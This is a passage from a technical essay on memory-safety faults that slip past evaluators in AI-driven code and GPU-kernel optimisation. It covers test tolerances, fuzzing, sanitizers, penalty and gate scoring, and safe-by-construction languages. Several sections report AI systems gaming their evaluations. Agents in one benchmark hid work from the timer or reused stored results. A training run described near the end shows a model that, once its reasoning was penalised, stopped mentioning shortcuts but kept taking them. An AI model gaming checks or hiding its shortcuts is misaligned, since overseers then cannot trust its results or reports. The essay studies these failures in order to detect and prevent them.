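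They found softmax, applied to each row of a matrix, the most troubling task. KernelBench tests it on one matrix of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, with random entries between 0 and 1. Each row's outputs must add up to one, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025. The test allows an error of up to 0.0001, 40 times that value.

KernelBench accepted three faulty kernels for this task. One lacked a barrier to protect shared memory, one skipped half of its outputs, and one stored every value one position too far to the right. A kernel with that shift also writes past the end of the array unless something guards the last write.

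This test can detect very little because every correct share is close to zero. The exponential of a number between 0 and 1 lies between 1 and 2.718, so the exponentials in a row add up to at least 393,216, and no correct share can exceed 2.718/393,216, or about 0.000007. Even a matrix of zeros therefore passes. On a smaller matrix, the kernel that skipped outputs and the one that shifted them had errors of up to 0.00077 and 0.00065 respectively, well above the tolerance.

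KernelBench also rejects correct kernels, so tightening the tolerance would not solve the problem. A tolerance that is too loose for softmax can be too strict for matrix multiplication. When Martínez and Sorensen used a textbook matrix multiplication to multiply a matrix by a vector, the result differed from the reference by up to 53.5. The kernel had only added the products in a different order, which changed the rounding errors. A more careful method of adding reduced the difference to about 0.03. Five generated matrix multiplications also failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001, because their default multiplication rounds the inputs.

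These results come from a version of KernelBench whose developers had already tried to fix such problems. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had removed 43 tasks when it used the benchmark. In some of them, the output hardly depended on the input. The average of a softmax, for example, is the same whatever numbers go in. The developers repaired many tasks and added an option to draw inputs from several distributions, though it is off by default. They still advise inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand.

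They also suggest comparing a kernel's runtime with the limits of the hardware, as Wafer's engineers did. An Nvidia H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4096 by 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, so a kernel that appears to finish sooner must be skipping work. This comparison helps catch kernels that return stored answers or do no work, but it is much less useful for catching a missing bounds check or barrier, because leaving one out usually makes a kernel only slightly faster.

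Martínez and Sorensen conclude that testing can never be good enough, and argue for kernels with machine-checked proofs, which they write in a language called Kuiper. Their softmax example alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because a smaller matrix exposed two of the faulty kernels, and Racecheck, Nvidia's race detector, caught the one without the barrier. The example is strong evidence against this test, but it doesn't show how often faulty kernels pass tests in general.

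### Testing other sizes and values

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to look for failures. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) fuzzed 24 small programs, some of them GPU kernels and some CPU stand-ins. Fifteen were correct, and the other nine contained faults that Sarkar had planted, based on documented mistakes by language models. All nine passed a fixed-size test like those in the benchmarks. Sarkar then ran each program on 30 random cases in each of two number formats, with sizes that included awkward values such as 3 and 1,025, and compared the outputs with a high-precision calculation. This flagged all nine faulty programs and none of the correct ones.

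One of the faulty softmax kernels gave wrong answers only at certain sizes. It processed each row in blocks of a fixed size and filled any spare slots in the last block with 0. Softmax adds up the exponentials of all the values, so the spare slots should have held minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. The exponential of 0 is 1, so each spare slot added 1 to the total. Rows of 256 numbers filled their blocks exactly, so they avoided the error, but rows of 3 left spare slots and gave wrong answers. The kernel failed 6 of 10 cases with small, awkward sizes and none of 10 with ordinary ones.

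Sarkar tested for wrong numbers, not invalid memory accesses, but the same input sizes matter for both. A kernel that works in blocks needs the bounds check only when the data ends partway through a block. A kernel without the check therefore passes if the tests use only multiples of the block size.

Some of the other planted faults are less convincing. One doubled every output of GELU, a common function in neural networks, and a test with a sensible tolerance would probably reject that.

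Sarkar repeated the experiment on five types of GPU, adding one correct kernel and one faulty one, and got the same verdicts on all five. But none of the planted faults involved timing, so verdicts on kernels with missing barriers may still differ between GPUs.

A companion study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), compared several methods of choosing the inputs. Each method was run 80 times on faulty programs and 128 times on correct ones. The table covers five of the methods.

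| Test inputs | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Widths of 128, 256 or 512 | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed widths | 71% | 0% |
| Widths of 1, 3 or 7 | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed widths, some invalid or infinite values | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed widths, many extreme values | 99% | 94% |

The results in the last two rows look better than they are. The checker treated any invalid number in the output as a failure, even when the input contained one and the correct answer was also invalid. It flagged almost every correct program for this reason, so it may have flagged many of the faulty ones the same way. Sarkar recommends small widths as the standard test and extreme values only for closer investigation.

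Small widths raised the detection rate from zero to 100% for one faulty softmax program and to 62% for another. But they caught a faulty attention kernel in only 25% of runs, compared with 50% for mixed widths. They might not have helped with SIMCoV either, since its missing boundary check caused a crash only on a much larger grid. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (2026) recommends sizes just below, at and just above the block size, such as 31, 32 and 33.

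According to *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026), bugs in such programs affect few inputs, but an input that triggers a bug usually produces many wrong output values. If so, comparing outputs works well once a test includes such an input, and the hard part is finding one. KernelBench's softmax test is an exception, because it accepted a kernel that skipped half its outputs.

### How the faults surface later

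A crash like SIMCoV's is the easiest late failure to notice. Wrong output is harder to spot, especially if it is always wrong in the same way. The softmax kernel that shifted its values gave stable results, so comparing two runs would not have revealed the error. Someone would have had to compare its output with a trusted version's, at a size where the difference exceeded the tolerance.

A synchronisation fault can also leak memory, so that the program never frees memory it has finished with. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Rust's standard library on Windows. One thread made some new per-thread storage visible to other threads before adding it to the list of storage to clean up. Another thread could see the new storage but still read the old list, and so fail to free its memory. A long-running program that starts many threads could gradually lose memory this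 way.

An out-of-bounds read can leak information if the memory it reaches holds someone else's data. Jung and colleagues cite estimates that memory-safety violations cause around 70% of critical security vulnerabilities. An attacker will look for the rare input that a test suite leaves out, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs offers little protection.

Races often show up as results that vary between runs. Nvidia's *Compute Sanitizer*, the manual for the company's error-checking tools, warns that races may cause occasional failures, or appear only when a working program moves to a different GPU. Occasional failures are hard to investigate because the program may work correctly whenever a developer tries to reproduce them.

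A fault may also appear after someone changes the compiler, the hardware or an unrelated line of code. Jung and colleagues give a short Rust program that reads an integer from uninitialised memory, checks that it is negative, zero or positive, and prints it. Every integer passes that check, but the check failed when they compiled the program with optimisation in Rust 1.88. Moving the print statement up one line made the check pass, and the program printed 0. The compiler could produce either result because reading the uninitialised integer is undefined behaviour.

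Programmers sometimes rely on what the hardware allows even when the language forbids it. On x86 processors, Rust's most widely used random-number library used special code to read numbers from misaligned addresses. According to a comment in the code, x86 permits such reads, so the library could avoid a possibly slower operation. But Rust forbids them on every processor, so code like this can work for years and then fail after a compiler upgrade. The Wafer kernel also worked until an upgrade, crashing on the next version of AMD's software, though its fault was using too much shared memory.

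### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Two large outages, both in code written by people, show how much harm can follow from a missing check and from a working one. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs inside the Windows kernel and looks for attacks using rules the company sends out as data files. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February 2024 the company added a type of rule with 21 fields. The code supplied only 20 values to compare with them, and the C++ function that fetched the values had no bounds check.

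This did no harm for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in its last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value. The company's 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there, so they did not expose the fault. A separate validator approved new rules on the assumption that all 21 values would be available.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a real condition in the last field, but the value for that field was missing. When the software tried to fetch it, it read past the end of the array and crashed the computers it was running on. By 29 July, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again. The company added a bounds check, supplied the missing value, and wrote tests with real conditions in every field.

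The software had no bounds check, and its invalid read reached memory that Windows could not access. Because the software ran inside the operating system, the whole machine crashed. If the memory had held different contents, the software might have compared the rule with unrelated data and carried on without any visible failure. With a bounds check, it could have refused the access and kept the computer running.

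Cloudflare's outage began with a check that worked. The company's network handles traffic for many websites, and part of it scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. According to Cloudflare (2025), this part reads a regularly updated file of features, the traits its model uses. To save time, the software reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features, although it normally uses about 60.

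On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare filled the file with duplicates and took it over the limit. The Rust code detected this and returned an error, but then called `unwrap` on the result, which made the program panic. Visitors to many websites saw error pages. Most traffic recovered after about three hours, but some services took more than five and a half. Cloudflare said the outage was its worst since 2019.

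On the usual 60 features, an unchecked unwrap would have behaved the same as a checked one, so a search scored on runtime and tested on ordinary files would not have penalised removing the check.

The panic still did a lot of harm, and in this case a quieter failure did less. Some customers were on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which gave every request a bot score of zero instead of returning errors. Those who used the scores to block likely bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. During the incident, Cloudflare moved two services back to the older version to reduce the damage.

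The main advantage of the loud failure was quick detection. An automated test caught the errors three minutes after they began, whereas a bot score of zero might have gone unnoticed for much longer. But finding the cause took about another two hours. The system repeatedly recovered and failed because it rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some versions were bad. The team initially suspected an attack.

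The older version also failed fairly predictably, which an unchecked unwrap would not guarantee. Better still, the code could have handled the error by continuing with the last good file, which is roughly how the engineers ended the outage. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases such files gradually, monitors the effects and automatically reverses bad changes. CrowdStrike also introduced staged releases. These measures limit the harm from an obvious failure, but they depend on detecting the problem, which is harder when a program fails silently.

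### Sanitizers, Miri and Racecheck

A sanitizer exposes some faults during testing by adding checks to a program when it is compiled. LLVM's AddressSanitizer detects out-of-bounds accesses, use-after-free and double frees. It typically halves the program's speed, which is acceptable in a test. Other sanitizers look for data races or uninitialised memory. According to Jung and colleagues, no sanitizer detects all undefined behaviour, partly because compilation discards some of the information needed.

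Miri, a tool from the Rust project, detects more by running the program in an interpreter instead of compiling it to machine code. It tracks which memory the program has initialised and which array each pointer belongs to. If the program uses a pointer to one array to access a neighbouring one, Miri reports an error even though that memory is valid. It also detects data races.

Jung and colleagues ran Miri on the test suites of the most downloaded Rust libraries. Of the 59,136 libraries that had tests and could be built, 4,595 (7.8%) showed undefined behaviour. Some of these may have broken only Rust's experimental rules about pointers, which Miri also checks, so this is not a count of missing bounds checks. Still, undefined behaviour is fairly common even in tested code.

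On a simple benchmark, the Miri interpreter took about 3,000 to 7,000 times as long as an unoptimised compiled program, so a test that normally takes a hundredth of a second could take a minute. Jung and colleagues consider Miri fast enough for most test suites but too slow for ordinary fuzzing.

Miri also can't run most code written in other languages, which limited its use on about a fifth of the libraries. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) reports running another tool on 10,478 test cases that Miri could not handle. That tool found eight previously unknown violations of Rust's rules.

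Each run of Miri follows only one of the possible orders in which threads can execute, though changing the random seed can make it try others. One fault in a standard-library lock appeared in about 5% of runs, so the 64 runs that Miri's repeated mode does by default would have about a 96% chance of finding it. *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025) notes that there may always be orders Miri has not tried. Code that passes today may also count as having undefined behaviour under a future compiler.

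These tools still need a test that triggers the fault. *Yuga* (2023) describes running Miri on 27 planted memory-safety bugs in Rust code. Miri found all 27 when it was given code that triggered them, and none when it was not. A sanitizer would probably not have helped in CrowdStrike's original tests either, because the wildcards kept the software from making the invalid read. For the same reason, *Miri* warns that the tool cannot show that code is sound, only that particular runs were free of the errors it checks for.

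Nvidia provides four tools for checking GPU code. Memcheck finds out-of-bounds accesses, Racecheck finds races, Initcheck finds reads of uninitialised memory, and Synccheck finds misused barriers. Memcheck is less precise than Miri about which array an access belongs to. If two arrays lie next to each other in the GPU's main memory, a read past the end of one reaches the other, and Memcheck reports no error. Developers can avoid this by setting Memcheck to leave a gap after each array. Even then, it would miss an access that stays inside the array but reaches the wrong row, as some of SIMCoV's accesses may have done.

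Racecheck is the most relevant of the four tools to deleted barriers, as the softmax kernel showed. It also warns about code that relies on the threads of a warp running in lockstep, as GEVO's version of lud did.

Racecheck covers only the small shared memory on the chip, so it can't detect races in the GPU's main memory, which threads in different blocks use to exchange data. It also missed the copying-unit faults in PyTorch's kernels, even though those involved shared memory.

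False alarms are another difficulty. Martínez and Sorensen saw Racecheck report races in Nvidia's own fast matrix-multiplication kernels and suspect the reports were wrong. Nvidia acknowledges that its tools sometimes raise false alarms and lets developers suppress them. But experts' kernels do contain real races, including some in Nvidia's CUTLASS library, so a report about a trusted kernel still needs investigation. An evaluator that rejected every kernel Racecheck flagged might discard some of the fastest correct ones.

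Combining these tools with fuzzing would address their dependence on good test inputs. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* explains why developers rarely do this for GPU code. Fuzzing a kernel on its own can produce false alarms, because it may supply inputs that the rest of the program would never pass. Earlier fuzzers also could not track which GPU code they had reached, and the tools that track this did not work with sanitizers. cuFuzz avoids the false alarms by fuzzing the whole program, and it records which GPU instructions each input reaches.

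## Adding safety to the score

Miri, Racecheck and larger tests can catch an unsafe program after a search has finished, but by then the search may have built on the fault for days. If the evaluator measures safety for every candidate, an unsafe program can lose to safer ones during the search. The evaluator then needs a rule for weighing safety against running time.

Researchers in evolutionary computation, the field GEVO comes from, call this problem constraint handling. Coello Coello's *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* surveys methods ranging from simple penalties to imitations of immune systems and ant colonies. The simple methods can do much of what code optimisers need.

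### A penalty added to runtime

With a penalty, the search no longer minimises running time alone but

T(x) + λ·V(x)

Here T(x) is the running time of candidate x, and V(x) measures how badly x breaks the safety requirement, for instance by counting missing checks. The weight λ sets how much running time one violation is equivalent to. *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 2000) calls penalties the most popular way to handle constraints, because they are simple and easy to implement. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that pursue a goal too single-mindedly. The agent should choose the action a that maximises r(a, s) − e(a, s), where r is the action's contribution to the stated goal in situation s and e is its harmful side effects.

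Choosing λ is the hard part. GEVO used no safety penalty on SIMCoV, but its results can illustrate the arithmetic. Let the original program take 100 units of time. Deleting the boundary check made it 1.2 times as fast, so the unchecked version takes about 83.3 units. The version that people later padded with zeros was 1.14 times as fast as the original, so it takes about 87.7. Suppose the evaluator correctly flags only the unchecked version as unsafe and adds a fixed penalty to its time.

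| Version | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the check | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unchecked | 83.3 | 86.3 | 93.3 | 103.3 |
| Padded | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 |

If the penalty is below 4.4 units, the gap between the two faster versions, the unsafe program still scores best. A larger penalty makes the padded version win, but only if the search has found it, and GEVO's search had not. When the original program is the only safe alternative, the penalty has to exceed 16.7 units. A penalty of 10 would therefore have failed in GEVO's search, although it looks sufficient in the table because the padded version is listed there.

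The right penalty also depends on the hardware. Liou and colleagues report that all of GEVO's edits together made SIMCoV 1.16 times as fast on a V100, 1.29 times on a P100 and 1.42 times on a 1080 Ti. If removing the boundary check accounts for a similar share of the gain on each chip, a penalty tuned on the V100 would be too small on the 1080 Ti.

Ideally, the penalty would equal p·L, the expected loss from carrying on when the unchecked assumption fails. The search would then keep harmless deletions and reject harmful ones. But ordinary tests can't measure p, and it changes with use, as it did between SIMCoV's small and large grids.

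If V counts missing checks, setting λ very high rules out sound deletions as well as unsafe ones, such as removing a check that duplicates another. The search may then settle on a safe program that is slower than necessary. Some researchers adjust the weight automatically during the search, but Deb and Agrawal report in *A Niched-Penalty Approach for Constraint Handling in Genetic Algorithms* that such schemes have generally been found to suit one problem and not carry over to others.

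### Hard gates and Deb's rules

A gate needs no weight. Most kernel optimisers already require a candidate to pass every test, and a safety gate adds one more condition to that requirement:

k* = arg max S(k), subject to C(k, w) = 1 for every w in W, and V(k) = 0

Nvidia's benchmark of 235 GPU programming tasks expresses a gate as a multiplication. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, give each kernel the score C·S, where C is 1 if the kernel passes validation and 0 if it fails, and

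S = 1 / (1 + (Tₖ − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

Tₖ is the kernel's running time, T_b is the running time of an already optimised baseline, and T_SOL is an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the hardware limit is 50, a correct kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. A kernel that fails validation scores 0 at any speed, so a large speedup cannot make up for a failure, as it could if failure only incurred a penalty. However, C here covers only the kernel's outputs, not its memory accesses.

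Deb's method, now a standard one, compares candidates in pairs. The course notes *Constraint Handling* give its rules, in which "feasible" means that a candidate meets every constraint:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

For code search, the objective is running time and the violation is V. The third rule helps when a search starts from a program that is already unsafe. A plain gate gives every unsafe candidate the same score, whether it has one fault or fifty. Deb's rules rank the version with one fault higher, so the search can move gradually towards a safe program. *Beyond Experience* ranks candidates in nearly the same way, with failed tests as the violation.

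A gate, Deb's rules and a penalty would all have failed to help with SIMCoV if V came from the same test that GEVO used. The unchecked version passed that test, so its V and its penalty λV would both have been 0, and its 83.3 would have beaten 87.7.

The larger grid would have revealed the fault, and an evaluator can save time by running such slow checks only on the top-scoring versions. GEVO passed four versions unchanged into each new generation, and testing only those would have taken four slow runs per generation instead of up to 256. Unsafe versions could still have survived for a while as ordinary parents, but none could have stayed among the top four.

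Gates also restrict which improvements a search can reach, because every intermediate program has to pass them. In the hand-tuned version of ADEPT, four edits together produced a gain of about 15%. Two of them broke the program unless a third was already in place, and the fourth needed all the others. GEVO still found them in a workable order, but it found the last three only in generations 47, 213 and 221.

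A search could also reach the safe version of SIMCoV through safe programs alone, by first adding the border of zeros and then deleting the boundary check. But the border saves no time by itself, so a search that keeps only faster programs would probably discard it. Deleting the check first does save time, but a working safety gate would reject the result.

### Keeping the objectives apart

An evaluator can also report time and safety as two numbers, (T(x), V(x)), and never add them up. Candidate a then dominates candidate b if

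T(a) ≤ T(b) and V(a) ≤ V(b), with at least one of the two strictly smaller

The search drops a candidate only when another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. GEVO's 1% error mode applied this rule to runtime and error. AlphaEvolve's `evaluate` function can also return several scores.

Suppose V is the number of invalid accesses that a memory checker reports when SIMCoV runs on a large grid. The padded version dominates the original because V is zero for both and the padded version is faster. It does not dominate the unchecked version, which is faster still, so the search keeps both. A fast but unsafe program can therefore remain as a source of ideas. This has some value, since the researchers learned from GEVO's unsafe program how much time the boundary check was taking.

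Someone still has to choose which program on the list to ship, and choosing the fastest could again trade memory safety for speed. Much of the search may also go to unsafe programs, because a candidate with a hundred violations is kept unless a safer one is at least as fast. It seems best to keep speed and safety as separate objectives during the search, then apply a strict safety check to the final choice.

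### What to measure

Each of these rules is only as good as its V. The easiest way to measure V is to count unchecked operations. In *Safer at Any Speed*, Popescu, Xu and colleagues (2021) measure the safety of Rust code by how much of it is free of unchecked indexing, because a person has to audit the rest. Such a count needs no test inputs and is the same every time, but it doesn't distinguish harmless unchecked accesses from dangerous ones. For example, the unchecked and padded versions of SIMCoV would get the same count, because neither checks its indices.

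A candidate can also lower its count without becoming safer. If a helper function skips the bounds check and a hundred places call it, a count of source lines records one violation instead of a hundred. The count may also miss library code entirely. In 27 Rust applications, Popescu and colleagues found on average 86 times as much unchecked indexing in the libraries as in the applications themselves. Their tool therefore searches the compiler's intermediate form of the whole program, where it can recognise every call to the standard library's unchecked functions. This method still misses accesses through raw pointers. Ordinary CUDA code has no unchecked functions to count, because all its pointer accesses are unchecked.

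Sanitizer reports are better evidence, because each one normally describes an invalid memory access. Nvidia's Memcheck might have distinguished the two versions of SIMCoV even on the small grid, if a thread at the top or bottom edge read past the end of the array. But a sanitizer checks only the code that its inputs reach. Because sanitizers are slow, a developer may run them on small arrays and time the candidates on large ones. A candidate with a separate fast path for large arrays could then get a clean report for one piece of code and a good time for another. Developers can make this less likely by using the same array sizes for both and changing the values between runs.

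Static analysis, which Salesforce's evaluator for Java includes, can check code that no test runs, such as the part of Claude Opus 4.5's cache policy that contained a double free. Its weakness is code that the tool can't analyse. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a language model inspects the source of every submission for signs of cheating before the submission runs, but some submissions contained precompiled machine code, which a source review can't assess. Similarly, an analyser that reports nothing when code is too complicated for it would reward complicated code. Counting "could not analyse" as a failure is safer, although this will also reject some good programs.

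Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for reward hacking, most often for trying to hide work from the timer or reuse stored results. To test the benchmark before release, they also ran the optimiser on every candidate problem and removed the problems whose loopholes it exploited. Developers could test a safety measurement in the same way before relying on it, by running a search against it and reading the winning programs.

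Every restriction also rules out some legitimate programs. Lin and colleagues forbid kernels from using more than one stream, a queue of work for the GPU, because some agents had hidden work in extra streams, but this also prevents legitimate kernels from using them. A ban on all unchecked access would also rule out fast code that someone has shown to be sound.

Somebody also has to think of the properties to measure. Wan and colleagues leave part of this to the model, which lists three to five safety constraints for the task before it starts. A second model then ranks the possible outputs by usefulness and safety, and the system stops if all of them break the constraints. On simulated tasks with software tools, the rate of unsafe behaviour in GPT-4 agents fell from 22% to 7%. GPT-4o ranked the outputs and GPT-4 judged their safety, so the two may have missed the same problems. A model asked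 to optimise a kernel might well list "never read outside the array", but the evaluator would still need a way to test whether the code obeys that constraint.

### Program analysis as a training reward

The same measurements can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A developer could take a reward with a capped speedup term, like the one in *AMDKernelVault*, and subtract λ·V, where V is the number of findings from a sanitizer or static analyser.

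The cap would make λ much easier to choose. In the SIMCoV illustration, a safe value depended on how much time the deletion saved, which nobody knew in advance. With a cap, the developer knows the most that any deletion can add to the score. If speed can earn at most five points, a penalty of six points per finding ensures that no speedup can offset even one violation.

Gaps in the analyser matter more in training than in a search with fixed weights, because the model may learn to write faulty code that the analyser doesn't flag.

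### The Gemini 4 Argon penalty

In October 2026, Google saw a penalty produce a similar result in a setting unrelated to memory safety. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

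During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, as measured by the frequency of words related to cheating, but the shortcuts did not become rarer. Features of the solutions associated with cheating rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of cheating stayed about level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, which might have happened anyway.

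The comparison with code search holds best when V is based on signs of unsafe code instead of the code itself. If an evaluator penalises comments such as "skips the bounds check for speed", or notes in which an agent admits to removing a lock, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to remove the check or lock without mentioning it. Reviewers would then lose the explanation that careful projects such as Chromium require.

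The comparison is weaker when V counts unsafe operations directly. A program with fewer unchecked accesses is usually safer, unless the accesses have moved somewhere the count doesn't cover, whereas a model that stops mentioning its shortcuts is no more honest. Google's result also came from training, which changed the model. A search with fixed weights can't teach the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but it can still select candidates whose faults the evaluator misses.

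Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same policy makes sense for code optimisers, because if the evaluator scores only the code, the agent's notes remain a useful place to look for mentions of deleted checks.

### Pruning the winning program

Developers can also remove unneeded hazards after the search, whatever score it used. GEVO's winning version of the hand-tuned ADEPT contained 1,394 edits, too many to review. Liou and colleagues went through them one at a time, measured the program with and without each edit while leaving the rest in place, and permanently dropped any that contributed less than 1% to performance. Only 17 edits remained, and the improvement over the original fell from 28.9% to 28%.

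The other 1,377 edits had together contributed 0.9 percentage points, so any unsafe changes among them had added risk for almost no benefit. A reviewer can also read 17 edits closely. The researchers traced the important ones back to the source code to find out what they did, but could not explain all of them. For example, one edit repeated a write to memory that the program never read again, and this made the kernel 1% faster on a P100. The researchers suggest that programmers either remove such edits or write new tests for them.

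Pruning of this kind selects for speed, just as the search did. Deleting SIMCoV's boundary check improved performance by 20%, so pruning would have kept that change. Removing ADEPT's warp-level synchronisation saved time only on the V100, so pruning would have kept the removal on the chip whose independent thread scheduling makes it risky.

### Restoring bounds checks with Nader

Nader, the tool that Popescu and colleagues built for Rust, starts from the unsafe operations instead of the edits. It searches for the largest set of bounds checks it can restore without slowing the program by more than a limit the developer chooses. It therefore improves safety under a speed constraint, which is the reverse of the usual gate.

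The idea came from a study of human-written code, which found that programmers were poor judges of which checks slowed their code. Popescu and colleagues restored every bounds check that programmers had removed from seven popular Rust libraries and ran 203 benchmarks. Performance changed by less than 1% in 64.5% of them. The checked version was more than 1% slower in 23.6% and more than 1% faster in 11.8%, perhaps because the extra instructions changed how the compiler arranged the code.

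A few checks slow code down a great deal. In a small function that copies an array, leaving out the checks made the code seven times faster, because the compiler could then replace the loop with a single block copy. The slowdown also depends on the machine. Restoring all the checks in the decompression program brotli-decompressor slowed it by 7.7% on the researchers' Intel server and 2.5% on an Apple M1.

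Nader first lists the unchecked accesses in the program and its libraries, replaces them all with checked ones, and compiles both versions. If the compiled programs are identical, the choice makes no difference. If they differ but run equally fast, Nader keeps all the checks. Otherwise, it has to choose which checks to keep, and trying every combination would take too long. Even 20 accesses give over a million combinations, which would take about 12 days to test at one second each.

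Nader therefore uses a shortcut. It counts how often each access runs and restores checks, starting with the accesses that run least often, until the program begins to slow down. It then tests a check on each remaining access individually and restores the ones that slow the program least first. On brotli-decompressor this took less than half an hour. The table shows the results for several limits.

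| Unchecked accesses left | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 263 (original program) | 0% |
| 41 | 0% |
| 11 | 0.3% |
| 9 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.4% |
| 0 | 7.7% |

Nader restored 222 of the 263 checks without slowing the program. The last check accounted for 3.3 of the 7.7 percentage points. Popescu and colleagues tested nine other applications. Two compiled to identical programs with or without the checks, and six ran at practically the same speed with all of them restored. Only one, a graph computation program, had a check that slowed it noticeably, like those in brotli-decompressor.

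Nader's results would probably be less favourable on code from a runtime-driven search. People had removed many of these checks on a hunch, whereas a search is more likely to keep a deletion if it saves time. But GEVO's 1,377 nearly useless edits suggest that a search also keeps many changes that barely improve speed, and Nader could restore any bounds checks they removed.

Nader is well suited to guarding against rare inputs. A check on a seldom-used path adds almost nothing to the benchmark time, so Nader restores it early, even if no test ever supplies the input it guards against. Restored checks can also reveal existing faults, as they did in Google's C++ code. However, Nader needs stable timings and a benchmark that resembles real use. It handles only bounds checks, so it can't restore missing unwrap checks or locks.

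Nader leaves accesses unchecked in the busiest loops, where restoring a check would slow the program most. In brotli-decompressor, nine unchecked accesses remain if the developer accepts a 0.9% slowdown. Popescu and colleagues suggest auditing these by hand, rewriting the code to avoid them, or proving that they are safe.

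## Restricting what the search can write and requiring proofs

A penalty or a gate acts only on the faults its measurement detects. To avoid this problem, some developers make the model write in a language that has no unsafe operations, run its code in a sandbox, or require a proof for each candidate. These designs still depend on other parts being correct, such as a library or a specification, and most of them restrict what the search can try.

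### A language without pointers

Dwivedula and colleagues designed such a language after cache policies written by Claude Opus 4.5 passed their tests despite having memory bugs, including a double free. In their framework, Vulcan, the model writes in Anvil, a small language based on C++. Anvil is safe because it has only numbers, arithmetic, conditions, loops with a fixed limit and some mathematical functions.

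| What Anvil leaves out | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | Invalid memory accesses |
| Heap allocation (requesting memory while running) and stored data | Memory leaks |
| Recursion and unbounded loops | Programs that never finish |

The Anvil compiler rejects any program that uses a feature its language lacks, so no test has to trigger a fault to exclude that program. It translates all other programs into C in under a second, and they run at normal speed.

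Such a language would be too weak on its own, because good policies usually depend on what has happened recently. Vulcan therefore comes with a library that stores the history and calculates averages, percentiles and similar statistics. One winning program looks through the last 18 readings of a signal by calling a library function with a position from 0 to 17. If a program passed a position that did not exist, the library would have to handle it safely. The search can't edit the library, so it can't delete a bounds check from it.

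The guarantee therefore holds only if the library is safe too. Its statistics code has about 1,000 lines, which people need to review only once, and the Anvil compiler has about 3,500. Anvil also doesn't guarantee that a policy is good or finishes quickly. The researchers still set a 100-second time limit when searching for cache policies.

Vulcan's best results are strong, but how strong depends on what it is compared with. The first task was to schedule jobs on spot machines, which cloud companies rent out cheaply but can take back at any time. Vulcan's scheduler saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple greedy rule. That was 4.9 times the saving of the best human-designed method (about $1.45), while an unrestricted search with the same budget saved about $4.31. When the scheduler could also choose between regions, Vulcan's savings were about 7% smaller than the unrestricted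 search's.

For cache eviction, Vulcan wrote a separate policy for each of 32 combinations of workload and cache settings. In one combination, 35.4% of requests missed the cache, about half the rate of two well-known policies, SIEVE and S3-FIFO. But Vulcan beat all nine existing policies in only two of the 32 cases, and came in the top three in 13. Its policies also took about 13 times as long to simulate as the simplest ones. Anvil adds no work at runtime, so the extra time must come from the policies' calculations and the statistics they use.

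The third task was to decide which data to move into a computer's fastest memory. One application ran 14% faster under Vulcan's policy than under an existing system, and three others ran equally fast under both. The 14% gain was on the benchmark the search had used for scoring.

### How much the model should control

Before building Vulcan, Dwivedula and colleagues tried a much tighter restriction. A simple existing rule picked eight objects that the cache might evict, and the model wrote only the function that chose among them. They ran the search for 50 rounds with LRU, which picks the objects unused for longest, and for another 50 with FIFO, which picks the oldest. The table gives the reduction in cache misses compared with plain FIFO, over the same ten workloads.

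| Policy | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|
| Model writes the whole policy | 1.2% to 13.66% |
| Model chooses from eight objects picked by LRU | 0.05% to 7.76% |
| Plain LRU, with no generated code | 0.04% to 7.53% |
| Model chooses from eight objects picked by FIFO | 0.01% to 0.19% |

None of the restricted policies had a memory error, but they were hardly better than the rules they started from, because those rules already determined most of the decision. In Vulcan, the model scores the cached objects itself and selects the statistics to use, which leaves much more room for improvement.

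Vulcan's restrictions still rule out some useful programs. In the scheduling task with several regions, one function decides whether to move a job before another picks the destination, so the decision to move can't depend on how attractive a particular destination looks. Developers also have to set up each task by hand, although this took only 62 to 104 lines of code, and a single template served all 32 cache cases.

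Anvil suits small decision functions inside a larger system. It has no arrays, so it can't express a GPU kernel or a sorting routine, which are the programs where deleting a bounds check saves the most time.

### Running evolved code in a sandbox

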